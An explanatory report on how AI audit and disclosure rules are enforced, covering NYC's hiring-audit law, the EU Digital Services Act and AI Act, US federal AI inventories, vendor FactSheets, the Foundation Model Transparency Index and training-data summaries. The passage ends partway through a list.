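# Enforcing AI Audit and Transparency Rules: Powers, Staff and the Limits of Audits

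## Audits, disclosure duties and the bodies that enforce them

Audit and transparency rules for artificial intelligence are laws that require companies and public bodies to disclose facts about the AI systems they build or use, to let someone check those systems, or both. Ethics guidelines included much the same provisions for years, but nobody was obliged to follow them. Laws are binding, though in practice only to the extent that a public body can identify violators and make them stop.

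Debate about such rules focuses mostly on three regimes. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to apply in 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated tools for hiring and promotion. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines assess the risks their services create and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, and separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and fit into many systems. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

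With software that ranks job applicants, for example, the provider is the company that develops and sells it, and the deployer is an employer that uses it to decide whom to interview.

### Disclosure duties and audits

A disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish information about an AI system or to give that information to an authority or an affected person. An employer using the ranking software might have to post test results on its website, hand records to a regulator, or tell applicants that a program scores them. According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report how many content moderators they employ and what languages those moderators know, explain the main parameters behind their recommendations, and open data to the authorities that monitor them.

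Audits check whether disclosed information is true, which a disclosure duty does not by itself require anyone to do. An audit is a structured check of a system or company against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. ISO, the worldwide federation of national standards bodies, defines the main terms in its current guidance, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). The criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares evidence. The evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information relevant to the criteria that the auditor can verify. The finding is the result of the comparison, and the auditee is the organisation being audited. In the hiring example, the criterion might be a limit on how far the share of women the software puts forward may fall below the share of men. The evidence would be the software's log of scores, and the finding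 would be whether the software stays within the limit.

An audit's value depends heavily on its criteria. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element, a pot can pass and still be dangerous. Similarly, ranking software could pass an audit for sex bias while marking down every applicant over fifty.

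The terms "evaluation" and "risk assessment" both overlap with "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. An evaluation is often part of an audit, and *Audit Cards* (2025) uses the word for the underlying test run on the model during one. A provider that measures how often its software disagrees with human recruiters has carried out an evaluation. This becomes part of an audit when somebody compares the number with a criterion and reports the result. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), written from an audit firm, distinguishes audits from risk assessments by their outcome. It argues that an effective external audit has to reach a result that others can act on, such as pass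 or fail, whereas a risk assessment can end in an open list of concerns.

An inspection is an examination of a particular product, process or installation, and it often requires considerable professional judgement. Carnahan and Phelps note that the findings generally apply only to the items examined, or to the batch they came from; US officials inspect meat and poultry this way for labelling and packaging. An inspector of ranking software might check the version and settings of the copy running in one employer's office. In law, the word also covers an official's visit to a company's premises. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, system or person meets the requirements, based on evidence from tests, inspections or audits. When the manufacturer issues the statement itself, the standards term is a supplier's declaration of conformity.

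*Pragmatic auditing* (2024) reports that people in standards work also distinguish between auditing a process and evaluating a product. For example, they would audit the provider's routine for testing its software and evaluate the software itself.

AI researchers use the word "audit" much more loosely than the aerospace industry does. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that examine how a system's parts work together, not just the model, and compared them with aerospace practice. An aerospace audit needs an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole aircraft is tested on the whole aircraft. The review found large gaps, and nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an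 existing one. A buyer therefore learns little from a provider's claim that its product "has been audited" without knowing who audited it and against what criteria.

### Who does the audit, and who pays

The usual way to classify audits is by the auditor's relation to the company being audited. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), which surveyed people who audit AI, is the source of the version most common in AI research. A company's own staff carry out a first-party audit, and a contractor it hires carries out a second-party audit. Someone with no contract with the company, such as a journalist, an academic or a regulator, carries out a third-party audit.

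Hiring software offers examples of the first two. In 2018, news outlets reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The reviewers had close access to the system and their employer could act on their findings, but the public rarely learns of such reviews or whether anyone followed their advice. The candidate-screening company pymetrics took the second route and paid outside researchers to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data. It then marketed the result as a "third-party audit". Many researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

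That dispute is partly about money and partly about terminology, because an audit by an outside firm that the company hires and pays goes by several names. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call it second-party. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary for product checks, classes it as first-party if the outside consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control, and reserves "second party" for those with a user's interest, such as a customer checking a supplier. ISO's auditing guidelines count certification audits and audits required by statute as third-party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired but independent auditor "external" and reserves "third-party" for auditors the company did not hire. The Digital Services Act calls its audits "independent" in the same article that makes the platform pay for them, and Meßmer and Degeling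 classify them as second-party because the platform pays.

Writers also disagree about whether outside investigations count as audits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points out that investigations by journalists, academics and non-profits, however much they have exposed, are not audits in the conventional sense. Lam and colleagues agree, and require that an auditor have formal access to the system. An outsider can submit invented CVs to ranking software and see the results, but cannot read its code or see how it scored last year's real applicants. Because definitions of "audit" differ, it is safer to ask who did the work, who paid for it, and what the auditor could see.

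### Before release and after

Audits also differ in when they happen. An assessment before release takes place while the provider can still change the design and before the system has affected anyone, while a post-hoc audit examines a system already in use. For example, the provider of the ranking software might test it on old applications before selling it. A year later, an auditor could examine how it ranked one employer's applicants. That employer may have changed the settings, and its applicants may be quite different from the people in the test data.

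Risk assessments and audits also tend to differ in scope. Meßmer and Degeling describe early risk and impact assessments as broad attempts to foresee effects on society, and audits of algorithms as tests of a narrower hypothesis on a data set or inside a system. The Digital Services Act requires both, with a risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks the Act covers, and a yearly audit afterwards. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the AI Act assigns checks before and after a system reaches the market to different bodies. An independent "notified body" assesses high-risk systems that need an outside assessment before they reach the market, and a national market surveillance authority takes over afterwards.

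Both kinds of result go out of date quickly because providers update models, the software around them changes, and users find new uses for them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

### The six steps of enforcement

An audit finding alone changes nothing if the auditee ignores it. Public bodies are responsible for enforcement, which means finding violations and getting them corrected. In New York City, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does this. The European Commission does it for the largest platforms, alongside national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators. Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities in each member state supervise most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models and some AI systems.

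Whatever the body, the work runs through six steps.

1. Know who is covered. The authority has to learn which employers use ranking software and whether the law reaches that software. From outside, an employer that wrongly decides it is exempt, and publishes nothing, looks the same as one that owns no such software.
2. Obtain evidence. This may be an audit report, a complaint from a rejected applicant, the log of scores or the program itself. Authorities under the AI Act can get at providers' documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.
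3. Assess it. Somebody has to work out whether the evidence shows a violation. If the employer never recorded applicants' sex, the log alone cannot show that the software favours men.
4. Decide. The authority turns its assessment into a formal decision, after hearing the company, and the decision has to survive in court.
5. Sanction. It imposes a fine, or orders the company to change the system or withdraw it.
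6. Check the correction. The US Federal Communications Commission has a routine for this with radio devices. The private bodies that certify the devices must also take samples from suppliers or shops, test them again, and report each year on what followed when a device failed.

A failure at any step stops the ones after it. An authority that does not know an employer uses the software will never ask for the log. If it gets the log but has nobody who can read it, it has no grounds for a decision. If it fines the employer but never checks again, the same software may go on ranking the same applicants. Even when every step usually works, the losses add up. Suppose each of the six steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others. Then about 26% of violations end in a confirmed correction. Making one step perfect raises that figure to about 33%, and if one step never works, the figure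 is zero.

This model describes only enforcement. Many companies obey a rule before anyone enforces it, because they think it right, because customers ask, or because they fear a penalty that no one has yet imposed. When a law requires an audit, the auditor carries out the second and third steps, gathering evidence and making a first assessment, and the authority does the rest. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for far more auditing of the leading AI companies, say that auditing complements regulation and does not replace it. Regulators in older fields make the same assumption. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, combines mandatory independent testing of children's products with market and import surveillance, civil and criminal penalties, and recalls.

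### Enforcement capacity

Enforcement capacity is the legal powers, staff, skills, information and money that an authority can use to find violations and get them corrected.

| Step | What it consumes |
|---|---|
| Know who is covered | Information, such as a register or a duty to notify; staff to look for companies that have not come forward |
| Obtain evidence | A legal power to demand documents, data and code; enough technical skill to ask for the right ones |
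| Assess it | Statisticians, engineers and lawyers, or money to hire them; computing to run tests |
| Decide | A power to make binding findings; legal staff and time |
| Sanction | A power to fine or to order changes; money to defend the decision in court |
| Check the correction | Fresh information about the changed system; staff who are not already busy with the next case |

Money, skills and legal powers can only partly replace one another. Money can buy skills, through salaries or outside experts, but only a legislature can grant the power to demand source code, and that power is of little use to an office where nobody can read code. Capacity also depends on governments setting up the authority and publishing its contact details. The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and contact points. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list of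 contact points had entries for eight of the 27.

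## What turns an ethics principle into an enforceable duty

Even a well-funded, well-staffed authority needs a rule it can apply, and many statements about how companies should use AI are too vague to enforce. Four tests help distinguish an enforceable duty from a principle.

1. A named addressee. The text identifies who has to act, closely enough that a company can work out whether it means them.
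2. Content specific enough to check. Two competent people with the same evidence would usually agree on whether the addressee has complied.
3. Someone entitled to check. A person or body has a right to the evidence and does not need the addressee's permission to see it.
4. A consequence for breach. Something happens to an addressee that fails, and the addressee does not get to decide whether it happens.

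"Employers should use hiring software fairly" identifies who must act, but not what they must do, how anyone would check, or what the penalty is. Suppose a city instead required every employer that ranks applicants by software to publish, by 1 January each year, the share of male and of female applicants it put forward, or pay $500 a day. Anyone could check whether an employer had published the figures, but checking their accuracy would require a law that also let an official demand the log of scores.

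### The guidelines of 2016 to 2020

In the second half of the 2010s, companies, governments and non-profits issued dozens of documents setting out principles for ethical AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of them, 88% released after 2016, and coded the principles in each. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68.

Most of these texts would not work as enforceable rules. Thirteen of the 84 did not specify an audience, and another 27 addressed several groups. The documents also differed on who is accountable for harm, variously naming developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry". The 24 that organisations wrote for their own members or employees were the clearest on this point.

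The guidelines agreed less on transparency than the count suggests. Depending on the document, transparency could mean releasing source code, describing how data are used, admitting a system's limitations, giving the evidence for using AI at all, or disclosing investments in it. A company could do any one of these and claim to have honoured the principle. Some guidelines called for audits, but Jobin and colleagues found that these proposals came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, while technical fixes came mostly from the private sector. The guidelines left unclear who should enforce any of these measures.

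AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, looked for enforcement mechanisms in a larger collection of AI ethics guidelines. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reported that only ten of the more than 160 guidelines, about 6%, had practical enforcement mechanisms. Private companies mostly made voluntary commitments, and governments mostly made recommendations to administrative bodies. The figure dates from April 2020, when AlgorithmWatch last updated the collection. It later ran out of resources to maintain the list and has kept the 167 entries online as an archive since 2024.

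The preprint *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 major AI ethics guidelines. Twelve discussed human oversight, control or auditing, but only two gave any technical explanation of how to put their principles into practice, and those explanations were sparse. Someone who breaks an ethics code might lose some reputation or membership in a professional body, but Hagendorff considers both threats weak.

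Hagendorff also cites a 2018 experiment in which McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work. Only some participants saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing. Their answers did not differ significantly from the other participants' on any dilemma. This is decent evidence that showing people a code does little by itself, but weaker evidence about codes in general, because the dilemmas were hypothetical and nobody stood to lose a job over the answers.

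### Training data, first as a principle and then as law

Many guidelines contained sentences like "Be transparent about training data." Under the AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

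| Test | The principle | The AI Act's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Named addressee | Anyone who works with AI | Providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU |
| Checkable content | Anything from the full data set to a line about "public sources" | A public summary, which follows a template from the AI Office |
| Someone entitled to check | Nobody | The AI Office |
| Consequence for breach | Perhaps some bad press | Orders and fines from the Commission |

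Some parts of the duty are easier to check than others. An official can find out within minutes that a provider has published no summary. Deciding whether a summary is "sufficiently detailed" takes judgement, although the template leaves less room for argument. Checking whether it is true is hardest, because a summary that leaves out an embarrassing source can look complete. To find the omission, the AI Office would need evidence from inside the company. The Act helps by requiring providers to keep documentation for the authorities, and the Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on another company's model.

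The duty began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. During that year, it set out who had to comply and was fairly specific about what they had to do, but nobody could penalize a breach.

The law also requires less than the principle did. A provider can publish an adequate summary and keep the data set secret, which some of the guidelines' supporters would hardly consider transparent. Legislators who want a duty that officials can check usually have to require one concrete act drawn from a broad ideal and give up the rest.

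### Did the guidelines replace law or prepare it?

Hagendorff argues that ethics appeals to companies partly because it is not enforced. By writing its own guidelines, a company suggests to legislators that self-governance makes a specific law unnecessary. He gives the example of the Partnership on AI, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. A company can point to its membership whenever somebody questions its commitment to legal regulation. He adds that even the companies that ask for laws tend to ask vaguely. Haas and Gießler ask whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce do more harm than having none.

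AlgorithmWatch, which counted the missing mechanisms, argues in the introduction to its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* that a public pledge is "not meaningless", because employees, advocacy groups and academics can try to hold the company to it. But it puts the burden of proof on the company, and considers it fair to assume that a pledge without a governance mechanism is window-dressing. There is some precedent for such pressure. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US military AI project, after its employees protested, although Hagendorff observes that fear for its reputation may have mattered as much as ethics.

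The guidelines also gave legislators material to draw on. In June 2020 Ienca and Vayena, two of the three researchers who surveyed the 84 documents, wrote a further survey, *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), for the Council of Europe committee that was examining whether to regulate AI by treaty. The preamble of the EU's AI Act refers to the ethics guidelines that the EU's expert group published in 2019. In the United States, a presidential order of December 2020 listed nine principles for federal agencies, including that their AI be transparent and accountable, and told the agencies to publish inventories of the AI they use.

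I would treat these views as compatible. Hagendorff gives good reasons why companies would want guidelines to stand in for law, but no evidence that guidelines led a legislature to hold back. Any delay in the EU was short, since the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years after its experts' guidelines. The guidelines did contribute to the law, but they supplied more vocabulary than content. They shared the word "transparency" but differed on what to disclose, so the Act's drafters still had to decide that a training-data duty meant the provider must fill in a template summary.

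### Promises with and without a law behind them

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These were better than most earlier guidelines because each company had signed by name and several promises were fairly concrete. But the commitments gave no outsider a right to inspect anything and set no penalty for breaking them.

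*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories on what they had made public. They averaged just over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Because the study counted only public evidence, a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero. This is a limit of the study and equally of the commitments, which gave nobody a way to find out more.

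An older case supports this. The IEEE, the world's largest professional association of engineers, has its own AI ethics guidelines. Haas and Gießler report that Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement them, although many of their engineers were IEEE members.

Companies choose whether to sign the codes of practice under the AI Act, but the underlying duties bind every provider. A company that signs and follows a code has an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't sign must show this by other adequate means. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code for general-purpose models, but the Act still applies to it. A second code covers labelling AI-generated content, and the Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2026, included more than 180 organisations.

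A signatory that breaks a promise in a code does not commit an offence by doing so, but it loses its most convenient evidence of compliance, and the AI Office can then ask whether it has broken the Act. Breaking the White House commitments had no such indirect consequence.

A code can also make a broad legal duty more specific, though not always specific enough. Commitment 8 of the code for general-purpose models covers who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Its three measures require the company to define and allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), give the people who hold them adequate resources, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

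An official can check the allocation of responsibilities by reading the company's safety framework, which must describe them. A healthy risk culture is much harder to verify. Even the allocation needed explaining, and in October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the commitment, with a detailed checklist for the first measure. The code makes the Act workable and the checklist makes part of the code easier to check, but a checklist in a report does not bind a company as the Act does.

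### When the addressee is the government

Public bodies also have transparency duties, which are often binding. Registers of government AI are now common, and *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 count of 69 active ones worldwide. However, there is usually no outsider who can make a public body comply with these duties.

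The American inventories have been studied the longest. The December 2020 order had the force of law and covered all federal agencies except independent regulators and those in defence and intelligence. Agencies had to post their first inventories by March 2022. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, searched for them late that year. They checked the web address that official guidance recommended, each agency's own site and the government's AI portal, and also ran general web searches.

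Of 220 agencies that the order might have covered, 168 (76%) had no inventory of their own and no uses listed in a parent department's. Some of them may have used no AI, and the order did not say whether an agency with nothing to list had to report that, so a missing inventory did not prove a failure to comply. But of 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using AI, 23 (47%) had published nothing. Published inventories also had gaps. For example, Customs and Border Protection's facial recognition service for travellers was missing from its department's inventory, even though the agency had set up a public website about it.

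Lawrence and colleagues say so many agencies ignored a binding order mainly because they lacked expertise, staff and leadership, and that vague instructions about which agencies and technologies the order covered made this worse. Agencies give similar reasons. Stanford HAI's later *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that 28 of the 42 agencies that filed compliance plans named barriers to responsible use, most commonly resources, expertise and technical infrastructure.

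Lack of capacity probably does not fully explain why agencies failed to comply. After the researchers released their first findings in December 2022, eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation. All but one of the agencies known to have posted inventories after that release fall under a law that gives the White House's budget office greater authority over their finances. The timing suggests that some agencies could comply once somebody was watching, though it does not prove that embarrassment or pressure from the White House caused the change.

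The position has since improved in one obvious way, with the consolidated inventory growing from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025, according to Das and colleagues. But agencies classify each use themselves, and the classification determines how much they have to disclose. Das and colleagues traced 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting people's rights or safety in 2024. In 2025, 44 of them fell outside the new "high-impact" category, so the agencies no longer had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for those uses. Twenty-eight of the 44 moved straight to "not high-impact", a change that required no justification, and agencies gave none for 18 of them.

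The rules do contain a serious consequence on paper. A 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, directs agencies to stop using an AI system if they cannot properly mitigate its risks. They had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what followed when its reporters contacted 28 agencies:

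- The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them, which exempted them.
- The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact.
- The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, among others, posted no update and did not reply.

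So the deadline had an effect, and Homeland Security later retired four uses in a July update. But the agency still decided whether a use was high-impact and whether the safeguards were good enough. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard if the agency reports the waiver to OMB. Reclassifying Copilot may well have been correct, but nobody outside the agency had to agree before the safeguards stopped applying.

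The Small Business Administration shows how far an inspector general can get without the power to give orders. The agency was one of the eight that responded after the 2022 findings, but it posted its first inventory only in March 2026, two months after that year's deadline. Its inspector general then found that the inventory omitted a pilot project for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the inspector general believed the project was high-impact because the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent, but the agency's managers disagreed. The inspector general had access to the evidence and used it to make six recommendations. The agency accepted them, and they stay open until it shows that it has acted on them.

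The UK and Canada have similar arrangements. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template on which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use and why they use them. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, but through policy, not statute, and no regulator can fine a department for publishing nothing. In Canada, *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) counted 42 organisations on the federal AI register, out of more than 200 departments and agencies. As with the early American inventories, the register alone does not show how many of the others use no AI.

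New York City's hiring law requires private employers to obtain independent audits, but the city relies largely on assurances from its own agencies. In 2023 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance in city agencies and made three recommendations. A follow-up audit of 27 August 2026 found that the city's technology office had "partially implemented" all three, according to Smart Cities Dive. The office had not yet set requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

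Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that the city still had no complete inventory, that agencies reported their own tools, and that some risk assessments were voluntary. The city pointed to its annual report on algorithmic tools, which listed a record number in March. The city council has passed laws to create a separate Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026, but by early September the city had budgeted six positions for it and announced nothing further.

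## What published disclosures reveal and what they leave out

The gaps in government inventories arise because the agency that has to disclose also decides what to write. Companies also decide what to write in most of their disclosures. How much an official can learn from a disclosure depends partly on who is supposed to read it.

### Four kinds of disclosure

A notice informs affected people that they are dealing with AI, for example that software will score their job application. A label marks content as AI-made, for viewers or for software that scans it. A public report describes a system or a company to anyone interested, including buyers, researchers and copyright holders. A confidential file goes only to an authority, so it can contain trade secrets and security details that companies would not publish.

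An official can check whether a disclosure exists, whether every required field has an answer, and whether the answers agree with one another and with the company's other documents. Finding out whether the answers are true usually takes evidence beyond the disclosure, such as a test of the system, internal records, or an employee who is willing to talk.

| Kind | What an official can check from the disclosure alone | What takes outside evidence |
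|---|---|---|
| Notice | It is there, legible, and covers the required points | Whether the company also uses AI where it gives no notice |
| Label | The content carries a mark that a detector can read | Whether unmarked content is AI-made |
| Public report | Every field has an answer, and the answers fit the company's other publications | Whether the answers are true and leave nothing out |
| Confidential file | The same, in more detail, and whether the file fits the public report | Whether the tests and records behind it are sound |

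A missing disclosure is the easiest fault to spot, but it does not prove a violation when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, as they do under New York City's hiring law. This problem is known as null compliance.

### Notices and labels under the AI Act

The AI Act splits notice and labelling duties between providers and deployers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and must put a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio, images, video and text. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They must also tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them.

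These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. The only transition period was for the machine-readable mark, which providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, companies that ignore the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

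*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai, gives the example of a shop that uses cameras to read customers' facial expressions and choose advertisements for them. The shop must put up a prominent sign. An inspector can check the sign by walking in, but a shop that runs the software without a sign looks like any other shop with security cameras.

Labels have a similar weakness. An authority can check a provider fairly easily by asking its image generator for a picture and scanning the file for a mark. OpenAI, which signed the voluntary code on labelling, reportedly uses both Content Credentials, which attach a record of origin to the file, and SynthID, an invisible watermark in the content itself. Neither helps identify a deepfake from a tool that adds no mark. To show that somebody should have labelled such a video, an official must first establish that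 it is AI-made, without the mark that would have settled this.

There is little evidence yet on whether companies comply. In August the European Commission counted the organisations that had signed the labelling code, but that count does not measure how much of their output they mark. The marking duty began only days ago for systems that were already on the market.

### What vendors tell public buyers

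The best evidence on how companies describe their own products comes from American local government. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, asks vendors to complete an "AI FactSheet", which has 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and governance. Vendors must complete one to join the coalition, which keeps a registry of the answers.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed 19 people who write or use FactSheets at vendors and public agencies.

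Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score. They were much worse at explaining how the products worked. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images" that didn't identify the images. Ten more named the type of data but rarely said where it came from or whom it represented.

Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. Vendors that gave results typically described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". No vendor reported results on a public data set, so a city that reads "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" cannot repeat the test or compare the product with a competitor's.

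The interviews suggest several reasons for this. The registry works as a marketplace, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Vendors also worried that competitors would get their answers through public records requests. Some had built their product on another company's model and could not say what data had gone into it.

The scale measures how much a vendor disclosed, so a detailed but false FactSheet would have scored well. The coalition's review would probably miss the false statements too, because it mainly checks completeness and leaves accuracy to each government. The vendors faced no legal penalty for giving little detail, so the study shows more about voluntary disclosure than about disclosure required by statute. But making the questions compulsory would not remove vendors' fear of competitors or their ignorance about other companies' models.

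Kuehnert and colleagues still think FactSheets are useful for starting a conversation. One agency official described a vendor that answered imperfectly but honestly because it trusted the agency not to play "gotcha". The agency and the vendor then worked on the system together. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify a product's quality based on its FactSheet alone, and suggest that governments add independent audits, pilots or tests.

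### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Developers of large AI models also vary a great deal in what they choose to publish. A team from Stanford, Princeton and other universities has measured this since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third and latest edition, scored 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each indicator on which a company disclosed enough. The indicators cover three areas:

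- 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy.
- 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company releases it.
- 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model, for what, and how the company handles incidents.

The team asks each company for a transparency report, scores it, and gives the company a chance to clarify or disclose more. For six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the team had to collect the information itself.

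The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and only slightly above the 37 of 2023. IBM got 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlap with the tests it uses to report its model's performance. If the training data include the test questions, the scores will overstate the model's ability, so a buyer cannot assume that published scores are a reliable measure of it.

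The 17-point fall exaggerates how much companies changed. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them stricter. It also added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, whose scores averaged under 22. Without these newcomers, the 2025 average would be about 49. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, reports that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

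Developers that release a model's weights can still leave out other important information. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all released weights, but their average score was only 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the information about data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### Training-content summaries

The AI Act's main public report also covers training data. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the data used to train it. The Commission issued the template for this summary in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's three parts. The first identifies the provider, the model and the broad types of data, such as text or images. The second covers the sources: public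 data sets, private data sets, material crawled from the web, users' data and synthetic data. In the third, the provider explains how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The law firm Slaughter and May notes that providers must publish the summary on their website and wherever else they distribute the model by the day the model enters the EU market. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027.

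The template is a compromise between disclosure and trade secrecy. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed a stricter version, objects in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that providers may give the size and composition of their data in broad ranges. The template also asks for less about licensed data than about other sources. Bria AI, which reported training an image model only on licensed data, therefore had relatively little to disclose and got high grades.

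Those grades come from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Three researchers wrote the quality assessment, and two of them work at the lab. The method breaks the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and, separately, its contact details. The evaluators mark each check as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient and weight it by importance. They combine the results into two grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights.

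AI Accountability Lab has also tracked how many summaries exist. In January 2026, almost six months after the duty began, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four documents that providers had labelled as summaries, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had none. Days after enforcement began, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39, including summaries from Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80.

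The large providers had the template and a legal duty to publish for months, but mostly published summaries only as the date when they could be fined approached. This is fairly strong evidence that enforcement powers affect whether providers publish. But some summaries still appear to be missing. The lab thought 20 were missing in August, about a third of those it expected, and 46 in December, slightly more than a third. These shares are rough because the lab's list is preliminary and one summary can cover several models. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may not need its own if it is a version of Luna.

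Enforcement has done less to improve the quality of summaries. In December, summaries from small and open developers such as Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative mostly had an A or a B. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness on every summary the lab had graded. Across all providers, 27 of the 64 graded summaries got D+ or lower for usefulness.

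The problems the lab described in August are specific:

- No provider named the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for domains.
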